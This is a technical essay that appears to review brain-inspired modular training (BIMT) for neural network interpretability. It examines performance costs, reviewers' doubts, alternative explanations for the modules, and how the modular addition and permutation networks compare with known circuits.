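The last network, whose neurons are arranged in three dimensions, classifies pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It starts out densely connected and becomes much sparser during training. Its receptive field, the region of the picture that the first layer reads, also shrinks, because connections from the outermost pixels disappear. Those pixels are zero in every picture, so their weights never affect the output, and any penalty on weights would push them toward zero, even one that didn't depend on connection length.

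The total size of the incoming weights is large for 38 neurons in the first layer. Pictures of these weights resemble the intermediate and higher-level features of convolutional networks, the standard networks for images. These neurons do more than detect edges, since each responds to some extent to patterns across the picture.

Most weights in the middle of the network are negative, and most of those leading to the outputs are positive. The authors call this "pattern mismatching". In ordinary pattern matching, the score for an 8 rises when the picture contains parts of an 8. Here, the patterns that the first layer finds mostly reduce the activity of neurons in the next layer, and activity in those neurons mostly raises the digit scores. A picture therefore gets a high score for 8 largely because it lacks the patterns that count against an 8. The appendix reverses the signs of the two layers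 in one sentence and in a caption, but elsewhere it agrees with the main text. Liu said the same pattern appeared with one, two and three hidden layers, and that he did not fully understand it.

The swaps also put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike. These results don't show a module for each digit or each kind of stroke. Liu said he could not be sure the digit network had meaningful modules. He thought the task might be too easy to have parts, since even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, gets more than 90% of the digits right.

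### How modest the performance drop is

According to *Seeing Is Believing*, BIMT makes networks interpretable with "no or a modest performance drop". The journal version supports this with averages over five random seeds on tasks including modular addition (addition with remainders) and composing permutations. The losses below are in units of 0.00001, and the ± figures give the spread.

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 penalty | BIMT |
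|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | loss | 520 ± 100 | 790 ± 80 | 740 ± 100 |
| Feature sharing | loss | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.5 |
| Composition | loss | 12 ± 5 | 18 ± 4 | 130 ± 30 |
| Slope from one example | loss | 7.8 ± 1.8 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 18 ± 4 |
| Two crescents | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
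| Digits | accuracy | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 98.4 ± 0.3% | 98.2 ± 0.3% |

The phrase is fair for accuracy. Accuracy stays at 100% on three tasks, and on the digits BIMT makes about 180 errors per 10,000 pictures instead of 150, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds. But accuracy measures only whether the right answer comes first, not by how much.

Compared with no penalty, BIMT raises the loss about sevenfold on feature sharing, about elevenfold on composition and a little more than twofold on the transformer task. The loss rises only about 1.4-fold on independence, but the network without a penalty already did badly there, with a loss more than 40 times as high as on composition. Sparsity in general does not explain the large increases, since the L1 penalty leaves the loss on feature sharing almost unchanged and raises it by half on composition.

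The errors are still small in absolute terms. A loss of 0.0013 on composition corresponds to a typical error of about 0.036, compared with about 0.011 without a penalty, for distances that range from 0 to about 2.8. Someone who wants to see the structure of the formula can easily accept the larger error, but it matters more to someone who wants to understand the most accurate network available, because the BIMT network approximates some functions noticeably less well.

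Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that he sees a trade-off between using fewer neurons and getting a lower loss, with no single best solution. Two neurons can approximate a square acceptably, and more can do it better. He said a weaker penalty might leave three or four neurons for each square and give a lower loss, but he had not tried it.

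## Three reasons to doubt the modules

The preprint of *Seeing Is Believing* had no score for modularity and relied on readers seeing the modules in the connectivity graphs. Liu, Gan and Tegmark submitted the paper to the journal *Entropy* in November 2023, and two of its three reviewers raised doubts that still matter. The journal published their reports with the authors' replies.

### What the reviewers asked

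Reviewer 1 liked the concept but wanted a definition of "modularity". If the word meant structural modularity, as in graph theory, the reviewer questioned whether some of the networks had modules at all, and asked how many there were and how strong the division was. The authors replied that they meant the graph-theory definition. They calculated Newman's Q for every task and reported that BIMT scored higher on all of them than training with no penalty or with L1. Reviewer 1 then recommended publication.

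The reply settled the definition but narrowed the claim to structural modularity, which is all that Q measures. To interpret a network, a researcher also needs its modules to have separate functions.

Reviewer 1 also questioned the usefulness of a method that lowers performance, and asked whether modules ever improve it. The authors pointed to continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. But they could not explain why BIMT lowers performance. The method encourages both sparsity and modularity, and they wrote in their published reply to *Seeing Is Believing*'s reviewer that it is "unclear whether performance degradation comes from sparsity or solely from modularity". On feature sharing and composition, the L1 networks had much lower losses than the BIMT networks, but this doesn't show whether modularity caused the difference,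 because a BIMT network may have far fewer connections left than the L1 network trained on the same task.

Reviewer 3 enjoyed the paper and called it a good first step, but doubted that the method would scale. The tasks were small, and the digit network, the largest, was already harder to read than the others. The reviewer also noticed that tiny changes to the starting weights altered the final network. Outcomes would probably vary more in larger networks, leaving little hope of finding a typical structure across training runs.

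The authors proposed ways to address these two concerns but did not test them. For scale, they suggested adding a hierarchy in which complicated modules divide into simpler ones. For replication, they wanted a theory of which networks are equivalent, to separate superficial differences from fundamental ones. The simplest superficial difference is the order of the neurons within a layer.

### Sparsity by itself

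BIMT's penalty is an L1 penalty with a different strength for each connection. Perhaps the modules come from the L1 part, and any network with so few connections left would appear to fall into groups.

Chance alone can produce high modularity scores in sparse networks. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a network of 200 nodes with no built-in modules, where each pair has a 2% chance of a connection. That gives about 400 connections, or four per node. If you divide the nodes at random into seven equal groups, each group will have about 8 internal connections. But there are so many possible divisions that one typically has about 36 in every group. Then 7 × 36 = 252 of the 400 connections, or 63%, lie inside groups, and Q is about 0.63 − 1/7 = 0.49.

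For S nodes with an average of c connections each, they give the approximate formula

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) · (2/c)^(2/3)

For 100 nodes, the formula gives a Q of 0.17 with 20 connections per node, 0.50 with four and 0.80 with two. Deleting connections at random would therefore raise Q substantially. BIMT's reported scores range from 0.16 to 0.63, but the formula applies only approximately to them because neurons in a layered network connect only to neighboring layers.

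Trees score higher still, and the BIMT paper describes its networks for modular addition and permutations as tree-like. *Communities and bottlenecks* analyzes a tree whose root has four children, each of which has three children, each of which has three more. It has 53 nodes and 52 connections. If each of the four branches is a group and the root is left by itself, each group has 12 internal connections, so 48 of the 52 lie inside groups and Q is about 0.69. Yet no group is dense, since 12 is the fewest connections that can join its 13 nodes. Tests against random networks don't necessarily reveal the problem, because most of the tree divisions in that study were statistically significant. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that some networks without obvious groups have a much higher Q than their random counterparts, while some with clear groups do not.

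A better control keeps the network's weights and changes only their arrangement. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, shuffled the individual weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times and checked whether the original divided into groups more cleanly than the shuffled copies. Shuffling leaves each layer with the same number of large and small weights but breaks the network's function, unlike a BIMT swap, which moves a neuron together with all its weights.

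Their L1 results support this doubt. In networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, an L1 penalty made the groups cleaner before pruning, but less clean relative to the shuffled copies. They concluded that L1 and squared-weight penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable" networks. *Seeing Is Believing* compares the Q of BIMT networks with that of networks trained in other ways, but not with that of shuffled copies of the BIMT networks.

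Sparse networks can also have real groups without any length penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that networks with 90% of their weights pruned often divided more cleanly than all 320 of their shuffled copies, though they remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Half of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, divided less cleanly than every shuffled copy. Sparsity could therefore explain BIMT's modules in two ways. The groups could be accidents of having few connections, which shuffling would reveal. Or they could be genuine, but a plain L1 penalty would have produced them too, which only a comparison with L1 can reveal.

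That comparison has to be made at equal sparsity. With A = 2 and y\* = 0.1, two neurons at random positions are about 0.67 apart sideways, so an average connection is about 0.77 long. The paper removes the length weighting by setting A to zero, which cuts every length to 0.1. At the same λ, the plain L1 penalty on an average connection would then be only about an eighth as strong, so BIMT could do better just by deleting more connections.

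If BIMT's modules turn out to have separate functions, sparsity alone probably won't explain them. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) scored how well hidden neurons divide into groups by function, and found that an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity, had a "surprisingly weak effect". Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the score most.

### Tasks that come apart on their own

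The modules may instead come from the tasks. In the independence task, y₁ does not depend on x₁ or x₃. A path from x₁ to y₁ adds error unless another path cancels it, and it adds to the penalty either way. Any method that fits the data and removes unnecessary weights should therefore split the network into two separate halves, whether or not the neurons have positions.

The task that the paper uses to compare BIMT with its partial versions is less obviously separable:

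y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃,  y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

Both outputs depend on all four inputs, so independent subnetworks can't solve the task. But the two products use different pairs of inputs, and after computing them, a network only needs to find their sum and difference. The paper reports that the BIMT network clearly contains two parallel modules, which could reflect this separable first stage.

Filan and colleagues found some support for the idea that modules come from the task. They trained networks to look at two digits, squeezed side by side into one image, and give the last digit of their sum. This task allows a separate group of neurons to read each digit. Relative to shuffled copies, these networks divided into groups more cleanly than networks trained on pairs showing the same digit twice, though their absolute scores were no better. Networks trained to fit several polynomials at once, a task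 close to BIMT's formula tasks, also formed groups. None of these networks were trained with a penalty on connection length.

The authors acknowledged to Reviewer 1 that it matters whether the task has a modular structure, and the journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* calls for a rigorous definition of such structure.

If the tasks supply the modules, the modules are still real, and BIMT would still be useful for showing a scientist that an unknown formula has two independent parts. But this explanation casts doubt on the paper's more ambitious goal of finding training techniques that induce modularity in networks that would otherwise lack it. BIMT won't help with a task that has no independent parts, and it may add nothing to L1 on a task that does.

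This fits the earlier results. Modules are clearest in the networks for the formulas, while the networks for the crescents and the slope task may each be a single module. Modular addition is harder to explain this way, because the paper reports three parallel modules even though the task has one answer that depends on both numbers.

### A tidier drawing

The drawings themselves may create the impression of modules, a possibility none of the reviewers raised. This argument follows from permutation symmetry and is strongest against the claim that the modules are visible to the naked eye.

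Take a hidden layer whose neurons compute σ(Wh + b), and let V be the table of weights that leads out of it. If P is the table that reorders the neurons, the next layer receives

(VP⁻¹) · σ(PWh + Pb) = VP⁻¹P · σ(Wh + b) = V · σ(Wh + b)

The first step works because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. Each input therefore produces the same output as before, and the prediction loss doesn't change.

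The other measurements don't change either. The plain L1 penalty adds up the same weights in a different order. For Q, any division of the old network into groups has a counterpart in the new one, with the same neurons together and the same weights inside each group, so the best possible score is the same. A program that searches for the best division may return a slightly different one if it depends on the order of the neurons, but that is a flaw in the search. The pruning curve stays the same because, at any threshold, the same weights fall below it and the remaining network has the same loss.

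Reordering the neurons within a layer changes only the wiring length and the drawing, but the drawing can change a great deal. Suppose each of 20 neurons connects to a different neuron in the next layer, with equal weights and in random order. Any two of the lines cross with probability one half, and there are 190 pairs of lines, so the drawing has 95 crossings on average. Reordering one layer can remove them all. The modularity Q is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 in both drawings, because the network consists of the same 20 separate pairs of neurons.

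A drawing of an ordinary L1 network leaves its neurons in their arbitrary initial order, so it will look tangled next to a BIMT network even if it contains the same modules. A fair visual comparison would first rearrange the L1 network's neurons in the same way, which is easy to do after training.

How sparse a BIMT graph looks also depends on how its lines are drawn. Every weight gets a line, however small the weight, but the graphs look sparse because, as the paper explains, people can't see very thin lines. Each line's thickness is proportional to the weight's absolute value divided by the largest absolute value in its layer. A weight of 0.2 has 40% of the maximum thickness in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, but only 2% in a layer whose largest is 10. One very large weight can therefore make the rest of its layer seem to disappear. Two drawings are comparable only if they use the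 same scale or if someone has first deleted the small weights and checked the loss.

*Seeing Is Believing* includes an L1 network trained with swaps and calls it reasonably interpretable. Since swaps can't improve an L1 network's structure, rearrangement must account for at least part of the visual improvement. The paper still rates full BIMT the most interpretable, "at least visually". The remaining difference could come from the length-weighted penalty, because under that penalty a swap changes how strongly later training pushes each weight toward zero.

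The layout argument therefore can't explain why BIMT has a higher Q than L1, but the geometry still might. Guimerà and colleagues also calculate Q for a chain, in which each node connects only to its two neighbors. A chain of 100 nodes, cut into ten stretches of ten, has a Q of 0.8, although it has no natural boundaries and any other ten equal stretches would give the same Q. A length penalty favors short connections, so it could raise Q by making a network more like a chain or a grid without giving it distinct parts. Ruling this out requires testing what the supposed modules do.

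### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions. Under all of them, L1 and L1 with swaps should differ only in their drawings, apart from chance and the optimizer's stored averages, so comparing the two is a useful check on the noise in an experiment. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) includes this comparison in its test of whether modularity merely helps people visualize small networks. In the table, "rearranged L1" means an L1 network with its neurons reordered to shorten the wiring.

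| Test | BIMT creates real modules (the authors' view) | Sparsity alone | Separable tasks | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT against L1, with equally many weights left | BIMT has the higher Q | Same Q | Both are modular if the task is separable | Same Q, and similar drawings once L1 is rearranged |
| Tasks that are not separable | Modules for intermediate steps | Q depends on how sparse the network is | No modules | Neat drawings without separate functions |
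| Distance between neurons with the same function | Shorter than in rearranged L1 | Same as in rearranged L1 | Short only if the task is separable | Same as in rearranged L1 |
| New random seeds | Same modules | Different groups | Same division of inputs and outputs | No prediction |
| Removing one module | One function lost | Several functions damaged | One function lost, but only on separable tasks | No cleaner than in rearranged L1 |

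## Modular addition and permutations compared with the known circuits

Modular addition and permutation composition allow a stricter test than the formulas did, because other researchers had already worked out how ordinary networks solve them. If BIMT's visible modules are real parts of the computation, they should correspond to parts of those known circuits.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours. For example, 40 + 30 is 70, which is one full turn plus 11, so the answer is 11. The network receives the 59 numbers only as symbols in no particular order, each with its own list of trainable values, called its embedding. It scores each of the 59 possible answers and predicts the highest-scoring one.

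Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned addition modulo 113. The circuit they found uses angles of the form w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency. It has three steps:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb), sin(wb).
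2. The middle of the network adds the two angles, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The main transformer in the study computed it at five frequencies and added the results. One frequency is enough in principle, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so its two scores add up to about 0, compared with 2 for the correct answer.

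Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. Four more runs from new random starting weights produced the same circuit with three or four frequencies each.

Not every network uses exactly this circuit. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59, the same task as BIMT's, and Tegmark was a co-author too. They call the circuit above the Clock. Many of their networks used another one, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Its scores are

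|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the center whatever their sum is. One circle therefore fails on those pairs, and the network needs other circles on which the same two numbers are not opposite. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in that study had embeddings that formed clean circles, while others had lines or curves in three dimensions. BIMT's network could therefore have a plausible circuit without matching the Clock exactly.

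### Two circles and a bow tie

In *Seeing Is Believing*, each number has an embedding of 32 values. A multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers takes the concatenated embeddings of a and b and trains on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. After training, the connectivity graph looks like a tree with three roots, A, B and C, in the embedding layer. In plots of the neuron values at each root, the 59 numbers form a two-dimensional circle for A, another for B, and a three-dimensional bow tie for C.

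The method succeeds in producing the circles that the first step of the known circuit requires, and they appear directly in the values of individual neurons. In an ordinary network, a circle can lie in any plane of the embedding space, so it may be spread across all the neurons. Researchers had to find the right plane first, using either a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies, or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

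The authors think the circles probably line up with the neurons because the L1 penalty also applies to the embeddings. A calculation supports this explanation. For a circle of radius 1 in the plane of two neurons, the absolute values at each point add up to 1.27 on average. For the same circle in a randomly tilted plane of a 32-dimensional space, they add up to about 4.5. Any L1 penalty is therefore more than three times as large for the tilted circle, whether or not the neurons have positions.

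The bow tie is harder to explain. The appendix of *Seeing Is Believing* describes the embedding as consisting of three different faithful group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each number so that adding the numbers corresponds to multiplying the matrices, and it is faithful if no two numbers share a matrix. For addition modulo 59, the only faithful representations in three dimensions are rotations about an axis, apart from a change of coordinates. A rotating point traces a circle, or an ellipse after such a change, so Module C, whose points form a bow tie, can't be a single three-dimensional representation.

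A bow tie needs at least two frequencies. For example, a point that moves sideways as cos t and up and down as sin 2t traces a figure eight. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pairing in one of their Pizza networks, where each main circle came with a second circle at twice its frequency. Numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the second, so the second circle works best for the pairs on which the main circle fails. Module C may combine two such frequencies in three neurons instead of four, which would save weights. A Fourier transform of its three neurons would show whether it does, but the BIMT paper doesn't report one or give the frequencies of A and B.

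### Why "majority voting" is the wrong description

Removing module A alone lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to 15.25%. Removing only B lowered it to 29.33%, and removing only C lowered it to 33.67%. Guessing would give 1.7%. The paper calls this result quite surprising and concludes that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction".

If the modules were reliable voters, removing one should do little harm, so the size of the drop already counts against this description. The three reported accuracies average 26%, which is too low for a literal majority vote, where each module votes for one answer and an answer needs two votes to win. For the full network to get every pair right, at least two modules would have to be right on each pair. If all three were right, any one could be removed without harm. If one was wrong, removing it would leave two correct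 votes, while removing either of the others would leave a tie. For every pair, then, at least one of the three removals would leave the right answer in place, so the three accuracies would average at least 33% even if every tie went to the wrong answer. If ties were broken at random, the average would be at least 67%.

The known circuit suggests a better explanation, which is that the modules' scores add up and no module can reliably pick the answer alone. The table shows this for ideal cosines modulo 59. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The frequencies 1, 4 and 16 are only an example, since those in BIMT's network are unknown.

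| Frequencies | Score of right answer | Best wrong score | Margin | Best wrong answer is off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 1.905 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 and 16 | 2 | 1.905 | 0.10 | 15 |
| 1 and 16 | 2 | 1.772 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 1, 4 and 16 | 3 | 1.878 | 1.12 | 15 |
| All 29 | 29 | −0.5 | 29.5 | any amount |

With one frequency, the best wrong answer is the neighboring point on the circle, which scores cos(2π/59), or 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer. With three frequencies, the right answer scores 3, and no wrong answer scores high at all three. For example, an answer that is off by 15 scores −0.03 at frequency 1, 0.99 at frequency 4 and 0.91 at frequency 16, for a total of 1.88. Removing frequency 1 reduces the right answer's margin over it from 1.12 to 0.10, a factor of nearly 12.

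With perfect cosines, even one frequency always gives the right answer the highest score, however small the margin. Mistakes appear when the scores contain errors, as they must in a small network that only approximates the cosines. Suppose each of the 59 scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Using all three frequencies would then give the right answer about 99.99% of the time. Using only frequencies 1 and 4, or 4 and 16, would give it about 45% of the time, and using only 1 and 16 about 65%. Accuracy collapsed in the same way in the BIMT experiment, but fell further.

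Several things could make the real drop larger. The modules' errors may be bigger than in this example, or they may depend on the inputs, as they do in a Pizza network. The frequencies matter too, since 1, 2 and 3 together have a margin of only 0.08. If modules were removed by setting their neurons to zero, the later layers may also have received values that never occurred in training, which could raise the scores of particular wrong answers. Setting each neuron to its average value instead would help check this.

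The paper reports only the three accuracies, but the wrong answers would be more informative. In the example, removing frequency 16 should produce answers off by 1, removing frequency 4 answers off by 4, and removing frequency 1 answers off by 15. If the BIMT network made three distinct kinds of mistake, each predictable from the remaining frequencies, this would show that its modules do different jobs within the shared computation.

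Networks trained without BIMT also depend on several circles. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), again including Liu and Tegmark, used a very similar multilayer perceptron in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. All possible frequencies are present in the random starting embedding, but only three to five circles remain after training. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, the largest circle alone gave an accuracy of 32.8%, and the three largest together gave 91.4%.

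The number of circles depends on the training. Ding and colleagues found that more circles survive with a larger embedding, and fewer with stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a different learning rule spreads a network's dependence over more frequencies. BIMT's strong penalty should probably leave about as few circles as the task allows, so losing any one of them should do great damage.

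There is a sense in which such networks do vote, but the voters are single neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with 512 hidden neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron has one frequency and one phase, which determines where on the circle it responds most. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

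cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where φ is the phase. Only the first cosine in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on the phase, and they cancel when the network adds up many neurons of the same frequency with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues prove that if every frequency has such a set of neurons, the total score has a peak at a + b and false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same pattern of single frequencies, aligned phases and diverse neurons in a generalized version of the task.

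He et al. call this majority voting, and the name fits better here because their network has plenty of redundancy. It has 11 frequencies with an average of about 47 neurons each, so losing one neuron hardly matters. Even losing a whole frequency would lower the margin only from 11.5 to 9.5 if the cosines were ideal, whereas in the three-frequency example the margin falls from 1.12 to 0.23 or less. BIMT makes the circuit easier to see by removing spare connections, but this probably also removes the redundancy that protects the result when a neuron or frequency is lost.

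Another argument for voting in the BIMT paper is that networks trained from different random seeds usually have an odd number of modules. An odd number of voters prevents ties when there are two options, but with 59 possible answers, three voters can still each choose a different one. An odd number also has no advantage in a network that adds up scores. Of the five transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, three had an even number of frequencies (the counts were five, four, three, four and four).

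### Permutations and their matrices

The other task uses S₄, the 24 permutations, or ways to reorder four objects. The network receives two permutations and has to predict the result of doing one after the other, which often depends on their order. Matrices can represent this because the order also matters when they are multiplied, but points on a single circle can't, because rotations of a circle give the same result in either order.

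The simplest useful representation of S₄ assigns each permutation a single number, its sign, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. A richer representation uses a tetrahedron, a pyramid whose four corners are all the same distance apart. Every permutation of the corners can be made by rotating the tetrahedron, reflecting it, or both, and the representation assigns the permutation the 3×3 matrix that describes this transformation.

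*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the circuit for modular addition to such groups. Its proposal is that a network turns the permutations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

If c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, whose trace is 3 in the tetrahedron representation. For wrong answers the trace is 1, 0 or −1, so a single 3×3 representation gives a margin of 2. Modular addition fits the same pattern, because the trace of a rotation by θ in the plane is 2cos θ.

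BIMT's network for S₄ reaches 100% accuracy with nine of its 32 embedding neurons active. *Seeing Is Believing* interprets this as an exact match with the representation argument, because a 3×3 matrix has nine entries.

The count is right, but the neurons don't match the entries of the tetrahedron matrices. One of the nine, neuron 22, is the sign, which can't be an entry of these matrices or a weighted sum of their entries. Let M be the sum of the 24 matrices, each multiplied by the sign of its permutation. Each entry of M measures how much the sign overlaps with the corresponding entry of the matrices. Multiplying M by the matrix of an even permutation only reorders the 24 terms, so M stays the same. Every column of M must then be a vector that all the even permutations leave fixed. The even permutations are the 12 rotations of the tetrahedron, and only the zero vector stays fixed under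 all of them, so M is zero and the sign has no overlap with any entry.

S₄ has one other irreducible 3×3 representation (one that doesn't split into smaller pieces). Even permutations act as the same rotations in it, so the argument rules it out too. At most eight of the nine neurons can belong to a 3×3 representation, and a full set of nine entries plus the sign would take ten. BIMT didn't find that ten-neuron design, though it would be sensible because adding the sign to the trace raises the margin from 2 to 3.

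A test in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. It looks for the linear formula that best predicts the nine neurons from the nine entries of the tetrahedron matrices. The best fit has an error of 0.56, meaning that it misses 56% of the total squared size of the embeddings. The paper concludes that the embeddings are not a linear transformation of this representation. The search also allowed for a change of coordinates in the matrices, but this adds nothing because a change of coordinates is linear. The problem is therefore ordinary linear regression, which explains why all 100 random starts of the search ended at the same error.

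An error of 0.56 is only slightly lower than the formula would average on random values. The formula has nine free entries to fit 24 permutations, so on average it would explain 9/24, or 37.5%, of random values, leaving an error of 0.625. The sign neuron accounts for some of the 0.56, but not most of it. If all nine neurons had the same total squared size, it would contribute 0.11 and the other eight 0.45.

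The paper suggests that the network combines several representations because the combination is sparser than any one of them. It estimates how many of the 216 embedding values (nine neurons times 24 permutations) contribute to the pattern by calculating an effective dimension from their entropy. The effective dimension is about 80 for the trained network and between 108 and 153 for three versions of the tetrahedron matrices. The suggestion is plausible, since an L1 penalty favors embeddings with many zeros, but it replaces the claimed match instead of explaining it. If the suggestion is right, the nine neurons would have no special connection with the nine entries of a 3×3 matrix.

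### Cosets

The same appendix gives a more promising description of the active neurons. Apart from the sign neuron, each is close to 1 for some permutations, close to −1 for others and zero for the rest. According to the appendix, these sets correspond to subgroups or cosets. A subgroup is a set of permutations closed under composition, such as the six that leave object 4 in place. Composing each of the six with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the six that move object 4 to position 2.

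Neuron 14, for example, is positive on four permutations and negative on another four. Each set of four is closed under a particular cycle of all four objects, so it is a coset of the four-member subgroup that the cycle generates. Neuron 15 has a similar pattern on two sets of eight. Other neurons are shifted copies of one another. For example, composing every permutation in neuron 8's pattern with a cycle of three objects gives neuron 10's pattern.

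Cosets also suggest how a network could multiply permutations without multiplying matrices. Suppose it has to apply b and then a. If b moves object 4 to position 3, and a moves the object in position 3 to position 2, then the combined permutation moves object 4 to position 2. Each of these facts means that a permutation belongs to a certain coset. A hidden neuron that combines the facts about a and b can raise the scores of the six answers that move object 4 to position 2 and leave the other 18 alone. If the network does this for the other objects too, the sum of the scores singles out one answer. As in modular addition, each part of the network narrows down the possibilities.

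This part of the BIMT analysis has held up better than the count of nine. The BIMT paper described the cosets before *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* appeared in December 2023. That later paper gave an account of how networks compose permutations based on cosets instead of matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, worked toward a single explanation. They describe a circuit based on what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation move onto one another. They also tested their explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy.

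The tetrahedron shows how the representation and coset accounts can both be right. The 3×3 matrices permute its four corners, and the permutations that take corner 4 to corner 2 form a coset. A neuron that tracks the position of a corner therefore fits both accounts. This may be why someone could see a representation in BIMT's embeddings by counting neurons, and cosets by reading the neurons' values.

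Something similar may hold for modular addition. Because 59 is prime, the numbers mod 59 have no subgroups of intermediate size and so no useful exact cosets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks use approximate cosets instead. At frequency 15, for instance, a full turn of the circle takes 59/15, or about 3.9, steps, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. The paper finds this pattern in both Clock and Pizza networks, with three clusters of neurons contributing to the scores in each.

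### What the connectivity graph adds

Researchers knew before BIMT that the circuit for modular addition has separate parts. The neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer fell into groups by frequency. The group for frequency 14 had 44 neurons, and its output weights contained almost only the sine and cosine of that frequency. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the weights of one Pizza network in the same way. Once they had expressed the weights in terms of the circles, each hidden neuron served only one circle. Both analyses needed a Fourier transform or principal component analysis to reveal the groups.

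BIMT's contribution is a network in which someone can find the circles without already suspecting that they exist. The graph narrows 32 embedding neurons to a few and shows which belong together, and an ordinary plot then shows the shape. For S₄, it narrows the search to nine neurons with values simple enough to compare with a list of permutations. This supports Liu's claim that the method is useful to someone who doesn't know the structure of the task in advance.

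The graph is much less helpful for explaining what the modules compute. For modular addition, the paper does not test whether the hidden layers calculate the sine and cosine of a + b, which is the central step of the known circuit, or whether they use the Clock, the Pizza or something else. It notes a recurring pattern in which three neurons in the first hidden layer feed one neuron in the second, but does not explain it. For S₄, the paper analyzes the embeddings but reports no ablations, so readers cannot tell which of the nine neurons the network needs or whether they form separate functional groups.

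The three modules for addition also don't meet the strictest test of functional modularity, because they all contribute to the same answers. Removing any one of them hurts performance on the network's only task, so they are poor candidates for removing a single capability.

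## Whether length adds anything to plain sparsity

BIMT adds length weighting and swaps to an ordinary L1 penalty. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network on one task with and without each addition, then compared BIMT with plain L1 on eight tasks. BIMT did better in both comparisons. But its networks may also have had fewer connections than the L1 networks, and that alone can raise a modularity score.

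### Five versions of one network

The comparison uses a single task with four inputs and two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. The authors trained a network with two hidden layers in five ways: with no penalty, with L1, with L1 and length weighting, with L1 and swaps, and with all three. They compared the results by eye, using one connectivity graph per method. In their view, the plain L1 network is fairly sparse but "neither modular nor optimally sparse". Adding either length weighting or swaps makes the network reasonably easy to interpret, and adding both produces the simplest circuit. With length weighting but no swaps, some long connections remain.

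On this task, full BIMT gives a higher loss than training without a penalty but a lower loss than plain L1. The preprint of *Seeing Is Believing* calls the increase over no penalty small, and the journal version calls it moderate. Neither version gives a modularity score for any of the five networks.

The appendix plots the loss of all five networks against the number of weights and biases left after pruning. L1 with length weighting did as well as full BIMT, and both did better than plain L1. Swaps therefore seem to add little or no sparsity here, which is plausible because a swap moves neurons without deleting anything.

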